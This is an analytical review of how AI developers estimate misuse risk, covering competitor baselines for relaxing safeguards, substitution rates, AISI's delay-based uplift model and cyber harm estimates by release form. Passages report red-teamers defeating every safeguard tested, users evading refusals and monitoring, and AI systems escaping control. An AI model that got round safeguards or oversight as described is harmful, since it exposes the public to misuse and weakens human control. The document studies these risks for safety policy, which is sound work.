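A company that wants to lower its safeguards because a rival's are weaker would first have to establish that the rival's model has the dangerous capability. This is hard even for a company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published test results that are incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated. It would then have to establish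 that the rival's safeguards are weaker, although developers keep some safeguards confidential and others are not visible in a model's behaviour. Overestimating the rival's capability and underestimating its safeguards both make it look safe for the company to lower its own, and competitive pressure makes both mistakes more likely.

Williams and colleagues argue that even with perfect information about the rival, total misuse risk stays the same only under certain conditions, and they name three for two equally capable models.

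Measuring risk against a rival's model assumes that malicious actors know about that model. Williams and colleagues call this assumption questionable, because information about a model's dangerous capabilities may not be public. A terrorist might pick a famous model over a more permissive one, and would then gain from weaker safeguards on the famous one. The virology platform's developers knew of a more permissive model, but the bird flu researcher stayed with weak Claude models. A company's transparency could also spread this knowledge. If OpenAI announced that it was relaxing a safeguard because a rival offered the same capability without one, it would tell blocked users where to find that capability.

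Switching must also be easy. Williams and colleagues think it usually is, but they single out the move from a closed model to an open one as potentially difficult. The hardware that Kimi K3 needs is one obstacle. Hosted access removes most of that obstacle, though the host may then monitor users.

These two conditions together determine the substitution rate. If 90% of blocked actors know about the rival's model and 80% of those can switch to it, the rate is 72%. The company's safeguard would then still prevent 28% of the harm at stake, even though the rival's model is just as capable. Since skilled actors switch most readily, those who gain from a lowered safeguard will tend to be less skilled.

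The third condition is that using both models together gives no extra help. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, citing Jones and colleagues' work on combinations of models. Two models with the same overall capability can have different strengths. Suppose that each model would add 70 units of harm per attempt if used alone without safeguards, and that the pair would add 90. A company that drops its safeguards then adds 20 units per attempt, even if every attacker already has the rival's model. Perfect knowledge and free switching don't prevent this, because the added harm comes from people who use both models.

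None of the six companies explains in its policy how it would check these conditions, and nobody has measured all three for any pair of models. A company that claims total risk would not change is therefore predicting what malicious users know and do, and it has a financial interest in the answer.

The claim fails more plainly for accidents. Someone who gets dangerous medical advice or encouragement to attempt suicide from a chatbot wasn't looking for a model that would harm them, so a refusal on one service doesn't send them to another to find one. The harm grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose a missing safeguard seriously harms one user in a million. A rival with 10 million users and no safeguard would cause 10 cases. If a company with 50 million other users dropped the same safeguard, the total would rise to 60.

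Williams and colleagues extend the point to loss of control over an AI system. If two risky models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, and they add that escaped systems might make each other more dangerous. Open-weight models bring their own accident risks. Tse and colleagues note that retraining on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, and that when a developer fixes a flaw, only downstream developers who choose to adopt the fix get it.

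### The race to the bottom, the asbestos mines and the replies

OpenAI's clause on rivals drew immediate objections from critics including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks (Fortune, 2025). Williams and colleagues describe the general worry that a baseline set by competitors lets the least responsible company choose the standard for all. When one company drops a safeguard, the others follow to avoid a disadvantage.

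OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits this race but does not prevent it. If a rival's model refuses 10% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's refuses 95%, OpenAI could lower its rate to 15% and still keep the promise. Other companies with similar clauses could also drop to just above the rival's rate. The main limit is the separate condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

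Another objection is that this reasoning excuses harm that companies cause together. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company can truthfully say that its precautions would have made no difference, since the other four exposures would have remained. Each company's marginal risk is therefore zero, even though the exposures together caused the worker's death. Courts in some jurisdictions still hold all five companies liable. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies could face similar claims, particularly if they had recognised a risk, protected against it and later weakened the protection because of a competitor.

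The analogy is imperfect in two ways. The first difference favors AI companies, because the mines exposed the worker directly, whereas AI misuse also involves a third person who decides to attack. The second counts against them. One mine's precautions would not have saved the worker, but one developer's safeguard usually averts some harm, because some of the people it blocks do not find the alternative or cannot use it, so an AI company that makes the mining companies' argument will often have the facts wrong as well.

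Other industries use relative baselines, but mostly under outside supervision. One principle in European transport regulation is that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, which stops standards from falling. In biology, the extra risk from one more laboratory working with a virus may count as fairly low if several already work with it. Regulators oversee all of these laboratories. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

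Defenders of the competitor baseline reply that even when a safeguard prevents no harm, refusals turn away honest users and screening takes staff and computing power. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring of its models at about 20%. If s × r were one for every type of actor, keeping the safeguard would not reduce misuse, and the company could spend the money on defences that work against every model. The asbestos analogy does not address this objection, because a court decides who should pay for harm that has already happened, while a developer has to decide where its next safety effort will do the most good.

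This reply works only when s × r is very close to one, which the conditions above suggest will be uncommon. It also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. Anthropic defines marginal-risk analysis in terms of risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose, but what rivals do can depend on what the company does. A visible safeguard can encourage others to adopt one or make regulation easier to pass, and visibly dropping one can do the opposite. The equation leaves out these effects, so a safeguard that looks worthless by this calculation may still be worth keeping for its influence on competitors.

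Another reply is that restricting models withholds their benefits. Kapoor and colleagues note that outsiders can study and adapt open models, run them without handing private data to the developer, and use them to compete with the largest companies. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, counts more than 140,000 published variants of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if they have evidence that makes them confident it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. It also objects to the practice of releasing open models only when they are less capable than the best closed ones, and notes that OpenAI approved its open-weight model gpt-oss partly because it trailed those models.

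Part of the commentary's case depended on the state of AI in August 2025, when it could claim that even the best models gave malicious actors only negligible advantages. A year later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's highest threshold for cyber risk. The benefits remain, but there is now more risk to weigh against them.

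Tse and colleagues, who come from two organisations, one of which releases open-weight models, accept most of these benefits but conclude that they are not enough to settle whether a particular model should be released. They recommend that developers planning an open release set lower capability thresholds than they would for a closed model, because they won't be able to reduce part of the risk by restricting access and monitoring use. An open release also permanently changes the post-AI baseline for every other developer. If a company publishes a dangerous model on the grounds that it adds little to what is available, the next company can cite that model to justify its own release for as long as copies exist.

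## Estimating risk from the effort misuse takes

The equation for the net effect counts each attempt as either blocked or not. Many safeguards instead slow down a would-be attacker, who may run out of time before getting enough help. In May 2025 AISI published a model that uses this delay to estimate expected harm. It developed the model with the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, the research training programme MATS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the model as the link between tests of safeguards and estimates of overall risk.

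The model's example is a novice trying to synthesise a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. AISI and its collaborators call it an uplift model, but they use "uplift" to mean the extra harm per year from all attempts, whereas U in the equation is the extra harm per attempt.

### From time spent to expected harm

The model has seven inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
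| a | Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| D | Expected damage per success | Expert judgement |
| f(t) | How the time people will invest in an attempt is distributed | Expert judgement |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no AI assistant | Expert judgement |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an unguarded AI model | Experts, using tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Q | Hazardous requests a person makes per day when nothing slows them down | Experts, using the same tests |
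| E(r) | Total extra time that safeguards cost over r requests | Tests of the safeguards |

For the world without AI, an analyst takes the chance of success for each length of attempt, averages over how long people are willing to keep going, and multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage per success:

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

The published equation has p_pre instead of p_none. This looks like a mistake, because p_pre would make the risk without AI equal to the risk with an unguarded model, and the paper defines p_none for the case without AI.

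The risk with a guarded model has the same form:

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

Here p_post(t) is the chance of success after time t when safeguards are in place. The analyst doesn't estimate this curve directly, but gets it by stretching the curve for the unguarded model:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Someone who makes five hazardous requests a day needs 20 days to make 100. If safeguards add 15 days over those requests, that person's chance of success on day 35 is what it would otherwise have been on day 20. The delay differs between people, so the analyst should average the resulting chances of success, not the delays. If half of all attackers lose no time and half lose 20 weeks, the average delay is ten weeks, but no attacker is delayed by that amount.

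The guarded model adds harm equal to R_post − R_none. The developer compares this figure with the highest risk it has decided to accept.

In a hypothetical example, people make 100 attempts a year, half lasting 4 weeks and half lasting 20. Each success does one unit of damage, so expected harm equals the expected number of successes.

| | Success after 4 weeks | Success after 20 weeks | Expected successes per year |
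|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 10% | 5.5 |
| Unguarded model | 10% | 30% | 20 |
| Guarded model | 1% | 20% | 10.5 |

The safeguards cut successes from 20 to 10.5 a year, averting 9.5. The guarded model still adds 5, because 5.5 of the remaining 10.5 would have happened without any AI. An analyst who used the misprinted equation would subtract 20 from 10.5 and conclude that releasing the model prevents 9.5 successes.

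### Evidence for the inputs

Tests of dangerous capabilities often reveal little about what people can do without AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team exercises, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model, end once the model produces it, and that reports on them rarely include a comparison with ordinary web search.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, to complete laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had leading AI models with their safety classifiers off, which roughly corresponds to the unguarded case. In the AI group, 5.2% finished the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference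 that chance could easily explain.

The trial therefore gives one rough point on each curve, at eight weeks, for models that are more than a year old. The curves might separate after eight weeks. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 monitored steps, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. People who planned to spend six months might have turned that progress into more successes, but the trial can't show whether they would.

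Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day. This is at best a rough upper estimate of Q, which includes only the hazardous requests.

Evidence on how long attackers persist comes mostly from conventional terrorism. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) studied 55 people in Europe and North America and found that planning and preparation generally began months or even years before an attack. Schuurman and colleagues call these timings suggestive because many records were vague or missing. Research published by the US National Institute of Justice found that preparations generally began less than six months before an attack, though international terrorists planned for longer. Both findings are in calendar time, which may include long stretches without any work.

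Neither source fits the novice in the model well. Most of the people Schuurman and colleagues studied chose firearms, and all of them had either attacked or reached an advanced stage before arrest. The sample therefore excludes anyone who lost interest after a few weeks, and a delay is most likely to stop such people.

In the example, the time people will invest has little effect on how many successes the safeguards avert but a large effect on how many the guarded model adds. If all 100 attempts lasted 4 weeks, the safeguards would avert 9 successes and the guarded model would add none. If all lasted 20 weeks, the safeguards would avert 10 and the guarded model would add 10. A developer could therefore be fairly sure that its safeguards are useful while having little idea how dangerous the guarded model is.

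The delay from safeguards is easier to measure, because a developer can pay people to test them. AISI reports that the expert time needed to defeat protections against biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, although its testers eventually succeeded against every system they examined. A novice might need far longer than an expert, or almost no time if someone has already shared a working method.

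### Fixed attempts and other assumptions

The calculation rests on six assumptions:

- A novice can cause large-scale harm by this route only after at least two weeks of work.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Attempts are independent of each other.
- The AI model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
- People make the same requests, in the same order, as they would make to an unguarded model.
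- They make a fixed number of requests a day and would gain little from making more.

AISI and its collaborators accept that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that errors overstate the risk. This is harder than it sounds for the fixed number of attempts, a, because a multiplies the risk both with and without AI. Suppose the guarded model attracts 20 extra attempts, with the same mix of durations, from people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. Expected successes rise from 10.5 to 12.6, so the model adds 7.1 instead of 5. A cautious developer who set a to 120 would calculate an increase of only 6, because the calculation would also add successes to the world without AI, where those 20 attempts don't exist. To get 7.1, the developer would have to set a to 142.

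Access to a capable AI model may lead to extra attack attempts. Schuurman and colleagues argue that people need to believe they can carry out an attack to stay motivated. A capable model could give them that belief, and a safeguard with a strong reputation could take it away before they send any requests. Risk models based on attack volume, such as the one in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, include a separate term for additional AI-enabled attacks.

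The risk model assumes AI affects risk only through time, but it can still count AI's help in avoiding mistakes, because the curve p_pre can include that help as faster progress towards success. However, D has the same value with and without AI, so the risk model leaves out any increase in the damage each success does. A 20% increase in that damage would raise the harm added by the guarded model from 5 to 7.1 units, the same increase as from the 20 extra attempts.

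Expected harm in the model is also proportional to the chance of success, so five times as many novice successes means five times the harm from novices. The total risk of an outbreak need not rise as much. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, slightly more than double. That fits a case where about a third of the original risk grew in proportion to novice success and the rest stayed constant. The forecasts included laboratory accidents, so a rise of less than fivefold does not contradict the model.

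When safeguards are strong, the assumption about unchanged requests can make releasing the guarded model appear to reduce risk. A person with 20 weeks who loses 19 of them to safeguards has the same chance of success as someone who used the unguarded model for one week. That chance may be lower than the 10% they would have had without AI. Real people can abandon a tool that wastes their time, so an analyst can allow for this by never letting p_post fall below p_none.

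### Adding an alternative

The model compares the guarded assistant with a world in which no AI assistant is deployed, so it leaves out the most important substitute, another company's AI model. Including it requires another curve, p_alt(t), for the chance of success with the best alternative.

In the example, suppose an alternative gives a 5% chance of success after 4 weeks and 18% after 20, and that everyone knows about it and picks the tool with the better odds. For each of the three original curves, the analyst takes the higher of that curve and the alternative's curve, p_alt, at each duration.

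| Expected successes per year | Without the alternative | With the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Developer releases nothing | 5.5 | 11.5 |
| Developer releases the guarded model | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| Developer releases the unguarded model | 20 | 20 |
| Averted by the safeguards | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Added by the guarded model | 5 | 1 |

The safeguards avert fewer successes because the 4-week attackers can now switch to the alternative. The guarded model had reduced their chance of success to 1%, but the alternative raises it to 5%, which restores 2 of the successes that the safeguards had averted. The 20-week attackers stay with the guarded model because it gives them a 20% chance of success, compared with 18% for the alternative. Nobody would choose the alternative over the unguarded model, so the total without safeguards remains 20.

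The guarded model adds less because much of the harm would now happen without it. Releasing it raises expected successes from 5.5 to 10.5 if the alternative doesn't exist, but only from 11.5 to 12.5 if it does. That one added success comes from the 20-week attackers, whose chance of success is two percentage points higher with the guarded model than with the alternative.

A developer that will release the model anyway needs the figure of 7.5 to decide whether its safeguards are worthwhile, while one deciding whether to release the guarded model or nothing needs the figure of 1. A company that confuses the two could correctly report that its guarded model adds almost nothing to what rivals already offer, then wrongly conclude that it can remove the safeguards, which would add 7.5 successes a year. Against a pre-AI baseline, the total harm from AI is 7 successes (12.5 minus 5.5).

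Percentages can mislead here too. Without the alternative, the safeguards prevent 9.5 of the 14.5 successes that an unguarded release would add, or 66%. With the alternative, they prevent 7.5 of 8.5, or 88%. The percentage rises even though the safeguards prevent less harm, because the alternative reduces the number of successes that the developer can influence.

Leaving out alternatives is cautious for the purpose AISI had in mind, because a developer trying to show that its model adds less risk than some limit will overstate the added risk. But the same omission also overstates the benefit of safeguards, so it would bias an analyst in favour of a restriction when weighing that benefit against the burden on honest users.

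The result also depends on how many people can use the alternative. If only half of each group can, the safeguards avert 8.5 successes and the guarded model adds 3. In Commey's model, actors search harder for a substitute when they value the capability more or can search more easily. At Commey's baseline rate for sophisticated adversaries, 7% would find an adequate substitute within 4 weeks and 31% within 20. Novices would presumably be slower. Because this share grows over time, patient attackers may be more likely to find an alternative during an attempt. The example leaves out this link because everyone in it has access from the start.

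The curve for the alternative should reflect any safeguards the alternative has. The AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the cost of defeating safeguards differed more than a hundredfold across four leading models. A blocked person's best alternative could therefore be either another company's hosted model or an open-weight one.

People may also use the guarded model and the alternative together. If that gave the 20-week attackers a 24% chance of success, the guarded model would add 3 successes instead of 1, and the safeguards would avert 5.5 instead of 7.5.

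Alternatives also limit what a developer can do if its safeguards fail after release. AISI and its collaborators simulate a sudden, complete failure. People partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the unguarded pace, so successes increase gradually. With the illustrative inputs, the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit, which leaves time to repair the safeguards or restrict access within the one month the developer allows itself. Withdrawing the model after such a failure would eventually reduce expected successes from 20 a year to 11.5 in the example with an alternative, compared with 5.5 without it.

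## Expected cyber harm under different access rules

The model of the novice and the pathogen covers one kind of attack and one form of release. Cybercrime includes many kinds of attack by people of very different skill, and the developer of an AI that helps with hacking can release it in several ways. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Wilber Sean Anterola and three colleagues estimated the harm each form of release would allow. They calculated the expected yearly harm from each kind of cyberattack, then scaled the results up or down for each form of release.

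Anterola and colleagues stress that most of the inputs are guesses. The model is still useful for seeing which guesses affect the result most, and adding substitution takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

### The $500 billion baseline

The starting point is the harm that cybercrime would do without AI. Anterola and colleagues put this at $500 billion a year, a figure they took from a GovAI report. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 27 estimates and finds that published figures range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. It then builds its own estimate from three parts.

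Losses to individuals make up about $200 billion of the total. Answers to a 2020 survey of about 10,000 US adults on six types of cybercrime imply an average loss of $49 per adult per year. Lukosiute and colleagues adjusted this figure for inflation and for the types of crime the survey left out. They then scaled it to the US adult population and, in proportion to economic output, to the world.

Losses to businesses and public bodies make up another $200 billion. In a UK government survey of 2,180 businesses, 43% reported a breach or attack in the past year, and about 16% of those suffered material harm. Their worst incident cost £8,260 on average, or $726 when averaged over all the businesses surveyed. Lukosiute and colleagues tripled this to cover other incidents, a multiplier they describe as a subjective judgement, and again scaled the result to the world. Fewer than 80 large businesses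 gave cost data, so including or missing one giant employer could shift the average considerably.

The last $100 billion is spending on defence. Market researchers estimate global cybersecurity spending at roughly $200 billion, but Lukosiute and colleagues counted only half of it because they assumed the other half pays for responding to incidents, which the business figure already covers.

The report gives a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and changing a single input can move the total substantially within that range. The report calculates losses to individuals by assuming that the six surveyed crimes account for 30% of cybercrime against individuals, but it also states that this share had fallen to 14% by 2024. Using 14% would raise losses to individuals to about $440 billion and the total to about $740 billion.

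As a rough check, victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. Scaling this to the world economy implies direct losses of $70 billion if victims report 90% of cybercrime and $630 billion if they report 10%. The reporting rate is probably nearer 10%, but people with large losses may be more likely to complain, which would make the $630 billion estimate too high.

The $500 billion leaves out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations, psychological harm and threats to national security. It includes money spent on defence, which organisations pay whether or not a particular attack succeeds, but Anterola and colleagues spread the full amount over successful attacks. If they had spread only the $400 billion of losses, all their estimates of AI's added harm would be a fifth lower.

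The interval is also too wide to check a prediction about AI against the yearly totals. A 0.2% rise in cybercrime would add $1 billion a year, and a 20% rise would add $100 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to reveal such incremental increases. They suggest watching for narrower signs, such as AI-written code in malware, criminals' discussions of AI tools and changes in the workforce of scam operations.

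### What public access would add

Anterola and colleagues divide attackers into five tiers, from low-skilled people who attack in bulk to states that can compromise systems on a national scale, and assign each tier two kinds of attack. They assume that without AI there are 80 million phishing attempts a year, in which attackers trick people into giving up their passwords. With a 10% success rate and $10,000 of damage per success, the total is $80 billion a year.

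The next case is public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and initially gave only to vetted organisations. The paper assumes that such access would lead to 20% more phishing attempts, or 16 million, and that 12% of the extra attempts would succeed. At $10,000 of harm per successful attempt, this adds $19.2 billion. The same calculation for all ten kinds of attack gives $67.9 billion a year. The last column of the table shows the results for a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

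| Tier | Kinds of attack | Harm without AI ($bn) | Added at Mythos Preview level ($bn) | Added at GPT-5.5 level ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing, common malware | 120 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| 2 | Business email fraud, ransomware against small firms | 140 | 23.25 | 23.25 |
| 3 | Ransomware and data theft at large firms | 150 | 18 | 6 |
| 4 | Attacks through unknown software flaws or suppliers | 60 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
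| 5 | Disruption of infrastructure, national-scale compromise | 30 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total | | 500 | 67.9 | 55.9 |

The two lowest tiers account for $49.65 billion of the $67.9 billion, or 73%. Anterola and colleagues caution that this share reflects a modelling choice and is not a finding, because they picked the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion.

The two models differ only in the third tier, where the assumed success rates of 60% and 20% come from a simulated attack on a company network. By the same arithmetic, a model that never completed the simulation would still add $49.9 billion. In this calculation, most of the harm therefore doesn't depend on the skill that sets Mythos Preview apart, and much weaker models could cause nearly as much. Public access to Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion compared with a world without AI, but $12 billion compared with a world where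 everyone already has a model at GPT-5.5's level.

Other assumptions could raise or lower the total. The higher success rates apply only to the extra attempts, so the 80 million existing phishing attempts still succeed 10% of the time. If existing attackers in the lowest three tiers also improved, the added harm would be about $164 billion. But the 60% success rate from a simulation may be far too high for real companies. The paper also lists a chance of success for each stage of a third-tier attack, taken from a ransomware scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Multiplying those chances gives 8.4%, which would cut the total to about $52 billion. Anterola and colleagues report the sevenfold mismatch between the two rates as an open question.

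They also assume that defenders gain nothing from AI. If better defences halved the added harm in the two lowest tiers, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.

### From access rules to multipliers

To compare forms of release, Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm in each tier by an exposure multiplier, which equals one for public access:

Exposure = access × capability × throughput × detection failure + leakage

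Access is the share of attackers who can use the model, and capability is how much of its ability is still available to them. Throughput reflects limits on how much they can do, and detection failure is the chance that the developer misses them. Leakage covers exposure that remains despite these controls, for example because someone steals the model.

Suppose that vetting admits 10% of attackers, who keep 80% of the capability, work at half speed and escape detection half the time. Multiplying these fractions gives 0.02. If leakage adds 0.01, the harm multiplier is 0.03, so the restriction removes 97% of the harm. Even perfect vetting could not bring the multiplier below 0.01, because leakage would remain.

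| Form of release | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted access | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.090 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

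Anterola and colleagues assume that vetted access would admit about 1% of attackers in the lowest tier but nearly all of those in the highest, because state hackers can pose as legitimate customers. The multipliers for those tiers are 0.001 and 0.090, so the other controls must remove about nine-tenths of the harm that remains after identity checks. A company that checked identities carefully but barely monitored its approved users would not achieve the $0.32 billion.

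The paper also calculates how far a restriction must cut exposure to keep harm within an acceptable limit. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, counts $1 billion in damage from a single incident as catastrophic. That is about 1.5% of $67.9 billion, so a restriction would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. For a limit of $500 million, the target is about 0.7%. Under the assumed multipliers, vetted access cuts exposure to 0.5%, which meets both targets, while safety filters cut it only to 58%.

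The 1.5% target would be 7.4% if the baseline were $100 billion and 0.74% if it were $1 trillion. The comparison with the law is also loose, since the model adds up a year of mostly small crimes while the law refers to single incidents. Anterola and colleagues use the $1 billion figure only to indicate scale.

The multipliers are guesses, not based on measurements. If the true values for vetted access were all just over three times as high, expected harm under vetted access would exceed the $1 billion limit. The conclusion about public access is much more secure, because even the lowest baseline in the interval gives an expected harm of $13.6 billion.

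Anterola and colleagues list the data that would have to replace their guesses:

- how often identity checks accept false applicants
- how often users get around refusals and monitoring
- how often attackers take over approved accounts, recruit insiders or buy access indirectly
- how well developers protect a model's parameters from theft
- separate harm estimates for each kind of attack, from victim surveys, breach records, ransom payments and insurance claims
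- how much AI helps state-level attackers
- repeated tests of several companies' models on simulated networks.

Some of these data may not be public, although incident reports under SB 53 and the EU's AI Act could eventually supply part of them. The list doesn't include what attackers denied access would use instead.

A survey in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) allows a partial check on the multipliers. Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong records about malware that spreads by itself between computers and damages data. Respondents, only 17 to 21 per round, imagined that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers build the powerful exploits such a worm needs. The median respondent in both groups expected less risk from a closed model with safeguards than from an unguarded open-weight one. The median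 respondent in both groups also expected less risk if seven vetted organisations had a four-month head start before open release. Respondents disagreed widely about the size of both effects, so the survey supports ranking open weights as riskier than filtered access but provides little evidence on whether the multipliers should be 2 and roughly 0.6.

The respondents also generally thought that safeguards would hinder less skilled attackers most. Anterola and colleagues assume the opposite for safety filters. In their table, filters remove 40% of the harm in the lowest tier and 55% in the highest. Reversing the order of the five multipliers would lower the total harm with filters from $39.3 billion to $33.5 billion.

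Rare, severe attacks could raise expected harm proportionally more under vetted access than under public access. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the imagined capability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm alone, while Anterola and colleagues' top two tiers together add $0.25 billion. If the fourth tier added $10 billion instead of $0.24 billion, the total for public access would rise by 14%, while the total for vetted access would more than double, to about $0.75 billion, because vetting removes less of the harm from skilled attackers. Halstead and Righetti were unsure whether any existing model had the capability, but found it hard to rule out for an unguarded open-weight model at Mythos Preview's level.

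### Adding substitution

The $0.32 billion for vetted access assumes that excluded attackers go without AI. The calculation that follows is not in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, but it uses the paper's figures. It supposes that a developer limits a model at Mythos Preview's level to vetted users, while a model at GPT-5.5's level is available to everyone else. If all excluded attackers used that alternative, it would add $55.9 billion. With a substitution rate of s:

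Harm averted = $67.9 billion − $0.32 billion − s × $55.9 billion

| Substitution rate (s) | Harm through vetted access | Harm through the alternative | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.32 billion | $0 | $67.6 billion |
| 0.5 | $0.32 billion | $28.0 billion | $39.6 billion |
| 1 | $0.32 billion | $55.9 billion | $11.7 billion |

The formula treats every attacker as excluded, although a few would pass the vetting and not need the alternative. Correcting for this would change the results by at most about $0.2 billion.

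If everyone switches to the alternative, the restriction loses more than four-fifths of its value. The remaining $11.7 billion comes from the third tier, where the alternative adds a third as much harm as the restricted model. In the two lowest tiers, the figures imply that the alternative adds as much harm as the restricted model, so the restriction doesn't reduce the harm from a phisher who switches.

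The result therefore depends heavily on how many low-skilled attackers switch. If 30% of attackers in the two lowest tiers and 95% of those above them switched, the restriction would avert about $47 billion in harm. If 90% of the low-skilled attackers switched instead of 30%, it would avert about $17 billion. In the earlier two-type example, the skilled actors' alternative mattered more because those actors accounted for most of the harm at stake. The result here assumes that phishing and common malware account for most of the added harm.

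Substitution also narrows the gap between vetted access and public access with safety filters. If blocked attackers have no alternative, vetted access averts $39 billion more in harm. If they all switch to an alternative, the difference is only about $6 billion, because filters push fewer people to switch than vetting does. A company deciding whether to replace filters with vetting should weigh that smaller figure against the benefits legitimate users would lose.

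Anterola and colleagues' multiplier for open-weight models is a weak reason to expect a restriction to backfire. Taken literally, it would double the alternative's added harm to $111.8 billion if the alternative were an open-weight model, and the restriction would increase total harm once more than about 60% of excluded attackers switched. But if an open-weight model served attackers that much better, many would already be using it and the restriction would not affect them. The multiplier may also partly reflect more people gaining access, which doesn't make the model more harmful in the hands of someone who switches.

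The $11.7 billion will also shrink as alternatives improve. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, and AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag implies that open-weight models reached its level between August and November. Once an alternative matches Mythos Preview and everyone can use it, the restriction averts almost no harm. All of these amounts scale with the baseline annual cost of cybercrime. With full substitution to a GPT-5.5-level model, vetted access averts about $2 billion if that cost is $100 billion and about $23 billion if it is $1 trillion.

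### SaferAI's nine risk models

The harm ratios in this calculation depend on one simulated attack in one tier. The research organisation SaferAI and its partners used a more detailed method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025. The paper's nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by elite state hackers, and include ransomware against small and large companies and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

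For each scenario, the researchers first estimated expected harm in a world where AI gives attackers negligible help. To find the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and multiplied together the chances of completing each necessary step. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. Raising one step's chance of success to 90% raises the total to only 37%, so help with a single step may make little difference when the others remain hard.

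The researchers then asked how the estimates would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular tasks from two benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench uses real software vulnerabilities. For a scenario involving ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts gave ranges of estimates, discussed their differences and answered again. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to take the roles of five different experts, for the other eight scenarios.

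Phishing by amateurs showed the largest proportional increase in risk from the best AI of late 2025. Claude explained this by citing AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about targets. Phishing is also the largest item in Anterola and colleagues' estimate. But this agreement is weak evidence, because both results depend on judgement and neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people.

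Estimated risk fell in two scenarios, elite espionage and ransomware against large companies, but this is poor evidence that AI hinders those attackers. Claude mentioned tools that create friction or mislead their users, but its estimates also had narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages. In the one scenario that both Claude and the human experts assessed, the experts expected much larger increases, sometimes more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

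SaferAI's researchers assume that every attacker has full use of the AI, either by defeating a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. They therefore estimate the harm an unrestricted model adds. They don't compare access rules or show how many blocked attackers would find an alternative.

The method could still help estimate the harm ratio because it links risk to benchmark results. An analyst could run a scenario once for the restricted model and once for the best alternative. If expected losses of $100 million a year rose to $200 million with the restricted model and to $150 million with the alternative, the ratio would be 0.5.

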